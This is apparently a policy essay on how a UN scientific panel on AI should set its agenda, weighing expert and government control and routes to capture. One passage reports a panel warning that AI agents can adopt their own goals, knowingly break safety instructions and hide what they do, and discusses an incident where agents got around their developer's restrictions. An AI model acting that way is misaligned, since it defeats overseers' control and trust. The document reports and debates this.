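Governments might accept an unwelcome answer more easily if they had asked the question. Scientists on national delegations would have defended the topic at home, and a minister who complained about the result would look inconsistent. The IPCC's record seems to confirm this, because governments have built climate agreements on its reports for decades.

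But IPCC governments control the text of the summary as well as the outline. Velasco and colleagues attribute the political buy-in at the IPCC to line-by-line approval of that text, which is separate from choosing the questions. To increase buy-in for the UN Panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise proposed that a council of governments approve the final report, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, because AI raises a wider range of issues than any earlier scientific panel has covered.

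In few cases do governments only set the questions or only approve the text. They did both for the 1.5 °C report, yet four governments refused to welcome it at the Katowice climate conference. The UN's committee on atomic radiation also suggests that acceptance doesn't depend only on government control, since other bodies rely on its work although no plenary of all governments sets its questions or approves its summaries. It is not a clean counterexample, because 31 member states send representatives to the committee and it reports to the General Assembly. Its subject is also much narrower than AI.

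The evidence for the premise is therefore weak in general, and weaker still for AI. The government with the most at stake, the United States, objects to the UN having a panel at all. Having Brazil or China help word the question would be unlikely to make the US government accept a finding about American companies. The premise is more plausible for governments without an AI industry, which have less reason to resist the findings and more reason to want a report that deals with their problems.

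### Government questions and scientific credibility

The main evidence that governments damage credibility comes from their approval of texts. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of understating climate impacts to reach political compromise. Tucker and colleagues call the line-by-line approval of summaries the IPCC's most serious independence problem. Bengio also used the summaries as his example of distortion.

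None of this shows that letting policymakers choose the questions does the same damage. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel and the US National Academies both take questions from outside while their experts control the text, and neither has a reputation for distorting its findings.

A better objection is that a one-sided question can bias an answer even if no one edits the text. One IPCC outline included emissions from planned infrastructure until governments removed the topic, and a reader who knows this may wonder what else is missing. Authors can protect themselves by adding neglected questions, as the Montreal Protocol's panel is allowed to do, and by stating publicly what they were not asked.

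Expert control does not guarantee credibility either. Tucker and colleagues criticized a panel that chose its own topics, and they said it was unclear whether the panel even set its own agenda. Readers who do not know how a panel chose its questions can suspect that the questions reflect the members' pet interests, as easily as other readers suspect that they reflect governments' interests.

Bengio's distinction between truth and preferences only partly supports his conclusion. How likely an AI agent is to evade its operators is a question about truth. Whether a report should focus on that or on the loss of clerical jobs is largely a question about preferences, because it depends on whose problems matter most. If truth and preferences should stay separate, scientists should have sole control of the answers, but they have no special claim to rank the questions. Governments still need scientists'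 expertise to rank them well, such as their knowledge of which risks are growing and which questions have any evidence behind them.

AI makes political questions more dangerous in one respect. Companies in a few countries hold much of the evidence, so questions about specific firms or models are also questions about those countries. A government could use a scientific panel to investigate a rival's AI industry. Climate questions can embarrass governments too, but emissions data are public, whereas an AI panel would have to ask companies for the evidence.

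### A voice for poorer countries

Poorer countries have little say in AI governance. Fudan University cites a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in any influential international process on AI. Pouget and colleagues note that the countries involved in the UK-led report were mostly high-income. The report's focus on risk also suited some of these countries better than others. The Irish representative on its advisory panel put on record a concern that the interim report was too negative, and countries that hope to build an AI industry may feel this more strongly. Many low-income countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of it.

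An expert panel can give these countries some voice. According to Ressa, the UN Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and health and agriculture came up very early because several members work in those fields. But more than 150 UN member states have no national on the Panel, and its members speak for themselves rather than for their countries.

The obvious objection to a call for questions is that the poorest countries do not answer it. None of them answered IPBES's call in 2018, perhaps because a ministry with one biodiversity official had more urgent work than filling in a long form.

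AI officials are even scarcer in such countries, so the same would probably happen if the UN Panel copied that procedure. A simpler channel might work better. On 19 June, governments only had to speak in the General Assembly, and Nepal did so alongside India and the UK. Uruguay spoke for the whole bloc of developing countries, which spared its smallest members the work. Bengio said afterwards that gaps between countries, the concentration of power and national sovereignty had clearly been central concerns for governments. The Panel's July report covers these subjects at length, but it was nearly finished by then, so its members must have chosen them on their own.

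The call might then add little on the broad themes, since experts from 37 countries are unlikely to overlook the AI divide. It would add more on the details. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in India, told the Geneva meeting that the capacity to oversee AI is one of the least discussed divides. A government with three officials to check a foreign hospital AI system could ask which checks matter most when it can do only a few, a question an expert panel might never think of.

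Even a well-designed channel takes input from governments but not from the people they govern. Linda Bonyo, whose organisation in Nairobi works on digital law, complained in Geneva that discussions of AI governance are concentrated there. Opening the call to groups like hers, as IPBES does, would help, though better-funded groups would again find it easier to reply.

The premise therefore holds for AI only if submitting questions takes few resources and small countries can submit them jointly. Otherwise, a call for questions will mostly collect the views of governments that already have influence.

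### Speed

Expert-led AI assessments are published much faster than the older intergovernmental ones. The OECD essay calls time the biggest challenge for international work on AI, and notes that it took almost ten years to create the IPCC and two more to publish its first report. The UN Panel's members wrote their first report in about six weeks.

The table gives a rough sense of how outdated the evidence would become over a long assessment cycle in AI. It assumes that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, the range the Panel cites, though such a trend is not reliable over six years.

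| Assessment | Who chooses the questions | Typical time | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment cycle | Governments, from scientists' drafts | Six to seven years | More than 1,000 times |
| IPBES assessment | Governments, from ranked requests | About three years | 35 to 500 times |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair and writers | About a year | 3 to 8 times |
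| UN AI Panel, annual report | Panel members | About a year | 3 to 8 times |
| Montreal Protocol panel, first advice on an exemption | Governments | About four months | 1.5 to 2 times |
| UN AI Panel, first brief | Panel members | Seven to twelve weeks | 1.2 to 1.6 times |

Even the fast reports soon become outdated. The July report has data up to May, which Ressa said already felt like a while ago. One of her examples was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, on which the best AI score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Policy can change just as fast. In June, as Tucker and colleagues recount, the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, then lifted the order 18 days later, before the Panel had published anything.

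The table also shows that governments can control the questions without making assessments slow. The Montreal Protocol's panel is quick because its experts are already in place, the questions are narrow, and no government has to approve the text.

The IPCC's delays also come mostly from writing and reviewing, which take far longer than choosing questions. Governments took only three months to settle the outlines for the seventh assessment. More than 600 scientists then met near Paris in December 2025 to begin drafting, and publication will follow in 2028 or 2029, according to AFP's *To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role* (2025). But choosing questions can also be slow, and the current wait at IPBES has lasted over two years.

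Three months is a small part of a climate assessment cycle but a quarter of the UN Panel's annual cycle. The Panel could hardly report every year if all 193 governments had to agree on an outline. It could if governments sent in questions by a fixed date and the experts chose among them, or if governments voted on the outline instead.

A wider scope also slows an assessment, whoever chooses the topics. Pouget and colleagues warn that it gives governments more to disagree about and makes it harder to move quickly. Governments asked for a great many subjects in June, and a panel that tried to cover them all would need more time or more people.

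The Panel had only six weeks to write its July report, which left little time to set out how it chose topics or handled disagreement. The report explained neither, and Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish a method for both. Its next annual report should show whether a full year is enough.

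## How each design can be captured

The UN AI Panel has not explained how it chose its topics, so some readers suspect AI companies or the Panel's donors of steering it. Critics tend to call this "capture", a term with a narrower meaning in the study of regulation.

### What capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each firm in an industry while costing each customer a few cents, so the firms organise and lobby and the customers don't. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline start up on the main long-distance routes since its creation in 1938.

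This account makes it easy to see capture wherever an industry does well. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An industry has captured a regulator only if its own deliberate actions repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Under this standard, anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required and show that the industry caused policy to move away from it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation.

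Assessment bodies don't regulate anyone, so the definition of regulatory capture needs adapting. An assessment body is captured when an interest, such as a company, government, donor or profession, controls its agenda or findings over a long period, against the purpose the body was set up to serve. Showing capture would require identifying the interest, a shift in the agenda or findings towards it, and a mechanism linking the interest to the shift.

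Much of what people call capture is only ordinary influence or honest bias. Island states used ordinary influence when they persuaded the IPCC's scientists to add tropical cyclones to an outline, and the outline was better for it. Honest bias is also common, since a scientist who has studied one danger for twenty years will probably think it matters more than other people do. The IPCC's 2011 conflict-of-interest policy separates strongly held views from conflicts of interest, and relies on a balance of perspectives in the author teams to deal with those views. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy make the same distinction in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, arguing that everyone has an identity, a past and professional interests, but a sponsor's money amplifies one set of interests far above the rest.

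When governments bargain openly over wording in a plenary, every delegation knows who wants what and can object. The resulting text may be worse, but no single interest controls it.

### Who pays for the research

Even an honest panel's findings can be slanted, because it reviews studies that other people paid for. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney looked for evidence on how companies influence what scientists study. According to the university (2018), 19 of the 36 articles they found showed that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. Fabbri's team also examined projects sponsored by food companies. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that about 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. A panel that reviewed these projects in good faith would see more research on exercise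 than on processed food, even if nobody had falsified a result.

Researchers disagree about how far the slant extends. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites studies that found commercial ties had skewed academic agendas and others that found no significant skew. Both kinds rely on surveys, interviews and case studies, which may miss influence that the scientists themselves don't notice.

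The best available comparison for AI is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and aligning it with its developer's intentions, and paid much less attention to what happens once people use it. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance, and the researchers found no papers on users becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

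The universities did only slightly better, with 6%. Company money therefore can't be the whole explanation. University researchers may lack the data, since the companies hold the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues also identified papers on these areas by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which will have missed some, and research on chatbots' effects on users has very likely grown since. The companies and universities differed more in how often their papers were cited. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies wrote fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities but received about 120,000 citations to the universities' 79,000. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, likewise found that papers funded by large technology companies were cited more, and that their authors drew on a narrower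 range of work. An assessor who starts with the best-known papers will therefore see the companies' priorities first.

Social media research shows how hard such ties are to see. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a tie if an author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. They found ties in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have found them in only 20%. Ties were common in research on why people share false headlines and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This resembles the food companies' pattern of drawing attention to customers' choices and away from the product.

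The measure is broad, and one past paper with a Google employee is a weak reason to suspect anyone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also can't tell whether companies change scientists' priorities or pick scientists who already share the companies' own. This weakens the charge of capture less than it seems to, because a company that deliberately funds scientists whose topics suit it is still steering the field. It hardly matters to assessors, because the literature has the same gap either way. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier paper by Bak-Coleman and others, says that people rarely consider industry ties when they weigh evidence.

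The UN AI Panel has already run into this problem. Tucker and colleagues point out that its July report warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, traces the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in the project through which Anthropic shared the model. The claims may still be true. A new model's developer may be the only one who has tested it, and leaving the subject out would have been worse, but the Panel could have told readers that the evidence came from the company selling the model.

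Questions from governments would help with some of these gaps. A health ministry might well ask whether chatbots are addictive, and the experts would then have to report how little anyone had studied it. An expert panel that starts from the existing literature may never notice the gap.

### Who sits on the panel

Authors can also favor an employer's interests. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest, and the quality of the articles didn't explain the difference. Assessment bodies also produce reviews of existing research.

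The first IPBES assessment covered pollinators and food production. Its authors included a scientist from Bayer and another from Syngenta, companies that make neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that the EU had restricted in 2013 because of the risk to bees. In a 2014 letter to *Nature*, Axel Hochkirch and two colleagues argued that scientists funded by agrochemical companies should not be lead authors. IPBES defended its selection, saying that it chose authors for their expertise and aimed for a balance of views. It had no conflict-of-interest policy when it made the selection. The plenary adopted one in January 2015, with disclosure forms and a committee to review them.

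The companies that employed two of the assessment's 77 experts clearly had an interest in its findings and a possible way to influence them, but the evidence that they did so is weak. The published assessment (2016) reported that neonicotinoids harm pollinators in controlled experiments and that there was evidence of harm to wild pollinators in the field. It called the evidence on honeybee colonies conflicting, as a sceptic would expect the companies to want. However, that description was fair, because a large field trial published the following year found harm to honeybees in Hungary and the UK but not in Germany. Two experts could do little on their own, particularly since outsiders knew who employed them and would read the chapter on pesticides carefully.

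At the UN AI Panel, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at US technology companies, according to Council on Foreign Relations fellow Tony Oweke, who doubts for this reason that the Panel can stay clear of the industry's influence. From the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, they are:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya
- Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind
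- Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta
- Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce

Other members have commercial links elsewhere. Román Orús co-founded a Spanish quantum computing and AI company, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a Chinese laboratory.

Andrei Neznamov, a member of the UN's AI panel, works on AI ethics at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in which the state has a majority stake. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members, Ukraine abstained, and its representative raised a potential conflict of interest over Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The representative said Neznamov managed the bank, but Neznamov is managing director of only one unit.

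The four company employees on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can't outvote the other 36 members, and no member has a veto. They could still influence the drafts of their working groups, where a few knowledgeable people can have a large effect. The Panel's findings so far don't suggest that they have protected their employers, since they include conclusions that companies selling AI agents would probably not have wanted. In announcing its September brief, the Panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It also said that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

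Some groups wanted stricter rules from the start. According to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*, several civil society organisations asked the UN to exclude industry-backed members and consult companies separately. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended an expert committee without direct ties to industry or government, but would allow up to three industry-linked specialists in each working group. The Oxford version would lose less knowledge about the newest systems than a complete ban, which would also have removed Tadesse, one of the Panel's members from Africa.

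Disclosure is a weaker measure, but it lets outsiders check for conflicts of interest. Members of the UN AI Panel have to declare their interests, but the July report contained no individual declarations, so readers have to trust that somebody has checked them. Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the European agency's approach, along with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

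### Who funds the panel

On 25 September 2026, four days after the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Byline Times published an investigation by Nafeez Ahmed. Ahmed alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reports that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's position, as set out by the Panel, is that members stay impartial because they disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, and that UN staff do not direct the science or approve the findings.

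In the July report, the Panel thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which belongs to a philanthropic group founded by eBay's creator, Pierre Omidyar. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted in *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), an article on the partisan American site BizPac Review. The size of the holding, the amount each donor gave the Panel and any conditions attached to the donations aren't known.

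A donor with shares in an AI company has an interest in how a UN panel describes that company. No published evidence connects the donor to the Panel's use of Anthropic's own account of its model in July, or to its choice of a failure at OpenAI, a competitor, for its first brief, though both could be cited as signs of influence. The OpenAI incident was also the obvious subject that summer. Omidyar money has gone to critics of the industry too. It helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, who accuse AI companies of neglecting the harms of their products. Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' attack on the Panel's independence, has also received Omidyar grants. A donor trying to shield its investment would be unlikely to spend money this way.

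Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the donor list is not evidence of capture. They object that disclosing who the donors are does nothing to manage their influence, and propose funding the Panel from pooled contributions, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular piece of work. This would remove the suspicion of capture with less effort than investigating each donor's portfolio, but the Panel would lose any donor who insists on earmarking.

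### When one school of thought dominates

Experts can narrow an agenda without anyone paying them to. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak calls a related process "cultural capture". He argues that financial regulators came to see the world as bankers did because they identified with bankers, respected their status and moved in the same circles. Strauss and colleagues note that AI researchers also move constantly between companies and universities, and trace much of the research on alignment and testing to a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes.

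Critics see this philosophy in the Panel's work. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the Panel's definition of AI with the OECD's. In 2019 the OECD referred to systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. The Panel's July report defined AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of people. Salvaggio attributes the change to the concern with existential risk associated with Bengio. He says this concern also serves AI companies, because warnings about an overwhelmingly powerful product are free advertising.

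The history of the definition only partly supports Salvaggio. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, more than two years before the Panel had any members, and the Panel's report includes a statement, which he quotes approvingly, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The argument about advertising has a deeper problem, because if both optimism and warnings about AI help the companies, nothing the Panel could write would count against the accusation. Companies also don't act as though warnings help them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI.

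Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the Panel picked the incident involving OpenAI's agents for its September brief and why it treated the incident mainly as a failure of the model. They see a familiar failure of secure design and oversight by a company. On their reading, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, given a fixed goal and weak rules. The Panel mentioned civil liability but stressed the difficulties of applying it to advanced AI, such as proving causation, whereas they think existing liability already gives governments enough grounds to act.

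The choice of frame does affect which remedies a reader will think of. A finance or justice ministry would probably have asked who pays for the damage. But the Panel also attributed the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training and deployment, and described the immediate lesson as a neglect of basic cybersecurity. The agents had got around their developer's restrictions, so it was reasonable to ask how they came to do it. The answer would also help a court decide whether the developer had been careful.

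Unintentional bias is enough to explain the emphasis. Several members study AI safety, and they chose the kind of incident they know how to analyse. Declarations of interest would not reveal this bias, because it is not financial. More lawyers and economists on the Panel would help, as would a published method for ranking topics.

### How interests reach the governments' questions

Governments can act in their own interests or on behalf of others. *How governments influence public health research* lists 17 documents reporting that governments influenced, or tried to influence, public health research, and most describe the influence as harmful. The literature is too small to show how often this happens.

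Governments can keep a subject out of an assessment by writing the exclusion into the body's mandate, as the UN General Assembly did with military AI. Such exclusions are public and may have a good reason, such as persuading rivals to take part. They can also last for decades. In 1996, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association, the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control. It also took away the sum the agency had been spending on research into gun injuries. The ban did not forbid research, but the agency largely stopped funding it until Congress provided new money in 2019. The lobbying, the restrictions and the drop in research funding are all on record, which makes this a much stronger case of capture than anything known about the UN AI Panel.

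Questions can also be worded to get a particular answer. In May 2001, two months after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the White House asked the National Academies which parts of climate science were most certain and most uncertain, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed from its full reports. Both questions encouraged an answer that stressed doubt. Within about a month, the committee replied that human activities were causing greenhouse gases to accumulate and temperatures to rise. It praised the full IPCC report on climate science but agreed that the summary put less emphasis on uncertainty than the full report did. The White House got an honest answer that it partly disliked because it had no control over the text.

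When anyone may submit questions, a well-organised group can submit enough to crowd out everyone else's. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, including 8.5 million produced by a campaign funded by the broadband industry. Submissions are harder to fake when only governments are invited, but far fewer are needed to dominate. So few governments answered IPBES's 2022 call that ten allied governments could have doubled the number of respondents. Counting requests per theme, as IPBES did in 2018, rewards this tactic. Extra copies of a request would make no difference if IPBES judged each theme on its merits.

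A company without a seat on a panel can also ask a friendly ministry to submit its question, and the experts will see only the ministry's name on the request. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of methods the AI industry uses to influence regulation. The most common involved shaping how people talk about AI, such as by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. Press coverage is a poor sample of lobbying because reporters never see most of it, but the coverage does suggest that a government's question can reflect a company's framing without anyone intending it. The Lab recommends binding rules for contact between officials and companies, based on those adopted for the tobacco industry.

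Interested parties can delay an assessment without disputing its content. The US Environmental Protection Agency began to reassess the toxicity of dioxins in 1991 and finished the first part in 2012, after several rounds of outside review. Chemical companies and their trade groups pressed for more review during that time. Each request could be defended, because more review usually improves an assessment. Governments that ask for a later date at the IPCC can make a similar defence, so it takes a long record to tell obstruction from caution.

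### The country groupings cut from the IPCC's 2014 summary

The best-documented dispute over government influence on an IPCC text took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary of the volume on limiting emissions. The scientists' draft included figures that sorted countries into four income groups and showed that much of the recent growth in emissions had come from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China.

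Saudi Arabia and other developing countries objected to the figures that grouped countries by income. The 1992 climate convention puts the main duties on a fixed list of developed countries, and income groups do not match that list. Saudi Arabia is a developing country in the negotiations but a high-income country in the World Bank classification that the scientists had used. A new agreement was due in Paris the following year, and no government wanted to arrive with an IPCC figure that put its country in a worse category. Every government had to agree to the summary, so the figures and the accompanying text were removed.

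At the same session, governments shortened the passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had coordinated the underlying chapter, complained in an open letter that they had removed almost 75% of the text, including anything that made even one government uncomfortable.

The report's authors disagreed about how bad this was. David Victor and two colleagues wrote in *Science* that countries needed to be grouped into better categories than the convention's, and regretted that governments had blocked the attempt. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied in the same journal that income groups weren't neutral either. Any grouping draws attention to some facts, such as recent growth, and away from others, such as emissions accumulated over a century. They thought the authors should have anticipated the objection and presented the data in more than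 one way.

The episode meets most of the definition of capture. The governments' interest is clear, the summary moved towards it, and the consensus rule was the mechanism. But the governments did not gain lasting control. They left the figures in the technical summary and the chapters, where anyone could find them, and the quarrel in *Science* probably drew more attention to the figures than they would otherwise have had. The episode is better described as open bargaining that damaged the summary. The case for calling it capture grows stronger if the same governments keep winning, and Saudi Arabia was again among those who pressed for most of the deletions from the outlines in 2025.

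In Berlin, governments did the damage when they approved the text, but they could have got much the same result earlier and more quietly by choosing the question. If they had asked at the start for emissions by the convention's two lists, the authors might never have drawn the income figures, and there would have been no draft containing them to compare with the final version. An AI panel will face similar choices. Asking about computing power by country leads to a finding about the United States, while asking about it by company leads to a finding about a handful of firms, and people will disagree about which to ask.

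For this reason, a body that takes questions from governments should publish them as submitted, next to the versions its experts finally answered. Some routes are much easier to see than this one, and others are harder:

| Route | Design it mainly threatens | How visible it is | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors shape the literature | Expert-driven | Low; many ties appear nowhere in the papers | Say who funded key evidence; list what nobody has studied |
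| Members' employers or outside interests | Expert-driven | Employers are public, other interests often are not | Published declarations; rules on withdrawing; limits per employer |
| Donors to the body | Both | Names are usually public, amounts and conditions often are not | Pooled funding; published amounts |
| One school of thought dominates | Expert-driven | Low for outsiders, obvious to rival schools | Members from several fields; a published method for ranking topics; questions from outside |
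| Mandate excludes a topic | Policymaker-driven | High; it is in the founding text | Regular review of the mandate; a separate body for the topic |
| Loaded question | Policymaker-driven | The wording is public, the motive is not | Experts may reword or add questions; original wording published |
| Allied governments flood the queue | Policymaker-driven | High if submissions are published | Judge themes on merit and ignore the number of requests |
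| Company works through a ministry | Policymaker-driven | Very low | Rules on contact between officials and companies |
| Delay | Policymaker-driven | The delay is obvious, the reason is disputable | Reporting dates in the founding rules |
| Governments cut findings | Either, if governments approve the text | High; drafts and chapters show it | Experts control the text; chapters published in full |

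## Mixed designs and a worked comparison

Most routes to capture are a greater risk under one design than the other. One response is to divide power over the agenda so that neither experts nor governments can steer an assessment alone. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several ways to do this, three of them in early 2025, while the UN was designing its AI Panel.

### A council of forty states

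*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed that the General Assembly elect 40 states to a council for three years. Each region would get three or four seats and the rest would be open to any state, though by custom each leading AI country would always have a seat. The council would approve the list of experts and the final text of the annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report, drawing on four working groups.

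Governments would influence the topics mainly at the start, by writing the working groups' subjects into the founding resolution: AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to it, and its use for development. Experts would choose the questions within these subjects. The council could ask for a special report, but the chair of the working group would decide whether to write it. Governments would therefore have little power over the questions but a good deal over the text, the reverse of their role in the Montreal Protocol's technology panel.

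The rules for the text address a criticism of the IPCC, where a single government can hold up a summary. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any council member could add a dissenting footnote, much as states attach reservations to treaties. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes. Under this rule, Saudi Arabia would have had to persuade 26 other governments to remove the income groupings from the IPCC's 2014 summary.

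A large bloc could still do that. The 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN are more than two-thirds of its members, so they would hold about 28 seats on a council that mirrored the Assembly, enough to rewrite any sentence they agreed to change. Approving the whole report would also take two-thirds of the votes, so 14 governments could threaten to reject it unless the experts changed a passage. Morse and colleagues limit the damage by letting the working groups publish their own reports as preliminary drafts without the council's approval.

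### An open call before each report

The IGF Policy Network on AI (2025) belongs to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy. It proposed that the panel start each research cycle with a scoping phase, reviewing the literature, consulting interested groups and issuing an open call for themes. An advisory committee drawn from government, business, civil society, universities and the media would review the suggestions before the panel discussed them. The panel would also publish the minutes of its meetings and take comments on its drafts before adopting them.

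This design answers the objection that governments do not speak for everyone they govern, because a digital rights group in Nairobi could propose a theme without first convincing a ministry. The literature review would show early which themes have no research behind them. Critics could read the minutes to see how the panel chose its topics, which they can't do with the UN AI Panel.

The Policy Network did not settle who decides if the advisory committee and the panel disagree. The panel would presumably prevail because it adopts the final reports, so this is an expert-driven design with a well-organised consultation. The committee could still filter what reaches the panel, and an open call attracts the groups with the most staff to answer it. Consultation also takes time, and a panel that had about three months to produce its first report could hardly have fitted in a call for themes and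 a round of public comments.

Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, suggested a simpler split, in which the panel gives both "solicited and unsolicited" advice. Policymakers could ask it questions, and it could raise other matters itself. How much it could do on its own initiative would depend on how much time policymakers' requests left.

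### Mapping rival policies

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) argue in *Cartography of pathways* that an assessment of policies can't be free of values, whoever chooses its questions. Even words such as "risk" and "efficiency" carry value judgements. They also argue, following the philosopher John Dewey, that people cannot fix a goal first and look for the means afterwards, because the side effects of the means may change their minds about the goal. Suppose governments tax carbon to keep warming below 2 °C as cheaply as possible. The cheapest response may include a great deal of bioenergy, which takes up farmland and raises food prices. Food security then becomes one of the goals, and some governments may reconsider the 2 °C target.

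Experts should therefore describe several policies that rest on opposing values and work out the consequences of each. Researchers and the people affected would define the problem together. Policymakers and other users would help select the policies to study, since a biased selection would skew the rest of the assessment. After the experts had finished their analysis, there would be a public debate, and then governments would choose a policy. Once it had been in force for a while, researchers would check its actual effects, and the next assessment would start from those findings.

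An AI panel could take this approach to the release of powerful models that anyone can download. It could compare unrestricted release, a delay for safety testing and a licensing system, and report how each would affect cyberattacks, prices and dependence on foreign companies. A government that had considered only cyberattacks might find that its preferred rule would leave its hospitals reliant on two suppliers. This approach addresses the objection that reports either prescribe policy or avoid the questions that matter most. It concerns how to word a question more than who may ask it, so a panel could combine it with almost any procedure for collecting questions.

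Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge that the work is laborious, that many researchers would rather do something else, and that governments probably don't want anyone to evaluate their past policies. Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on limiting emissions, had met this resistance himself. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he warned that the IPCC risked becoming less relevant unless it found a way to present assessments of climate policy in the summaries governments approve.

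Beck and Mahony (2018) raise a more fundamental objection in *The politics of anticipation*. They argue that a published pathway affects which futures politicians consider possible. In 2007 the IPCC was selecting a few emission pathways for climate modellers to use. Only one modelling group had produced the most ambitious candidate, which depended on burning plants for energy and burying the carbon on a huge scale. Several scientists argued that leaving it out would itself prescribe policy, by removing that future from consideration. A committee checked the modelling, other groups reproduced the result with the same unproven technology, and the IPCC included the pathway. It was later used as evidence that limiting warming to 2 °C was still feasible, and it informed the Paris Agreement. The committee had tested whether the pathway was technically sound, but not whether societies would want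 it or could bring it about. Leaving the pathway out would have influenced policy too, so their objection mainly supports letting more people take part in the selection and stating the assumptions prominently.

Experts do not avoid the problem by declining to select. The IPCC's working group on limiting emissions accepts any scenario that passes basic checks, partly to stay neutral. Nappo reports in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* that about 90% of the scenarios in the latest assessment share one "middle-of-the-road" assumption about how the world will develop. Treaty negotiators can use these scenarios to see what the temperature goals require, but they are less useful to a government planning for a future of regional conflict. An AI panel that answered whatever questions it received could produce an equally lopsided report.

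### Twelve places for eighty topics

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of rule affects the agenda. A panel of 40 members can cover 12 topics a year. Governments send it 60 questions, and its members have 20 topics of their own, so it has to leave out 68 of the 80.

The topics fall into four kinds. Some concern effects that many countries already feel, such as those on jobs, schools and fraud. Others concern access to AI, including computing power and local languages. Others are narrow questions that matter to a few governments, such as which checks three inspectors should do first on an imported hospital system. The rest are early warnings about risks that few people outside the field have heard of.

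The panel could fill its 12 places in three ways:

- **Expert choice.** The members choose all 12. Suppose they take nine topics from their own list and three from the governments' questions.
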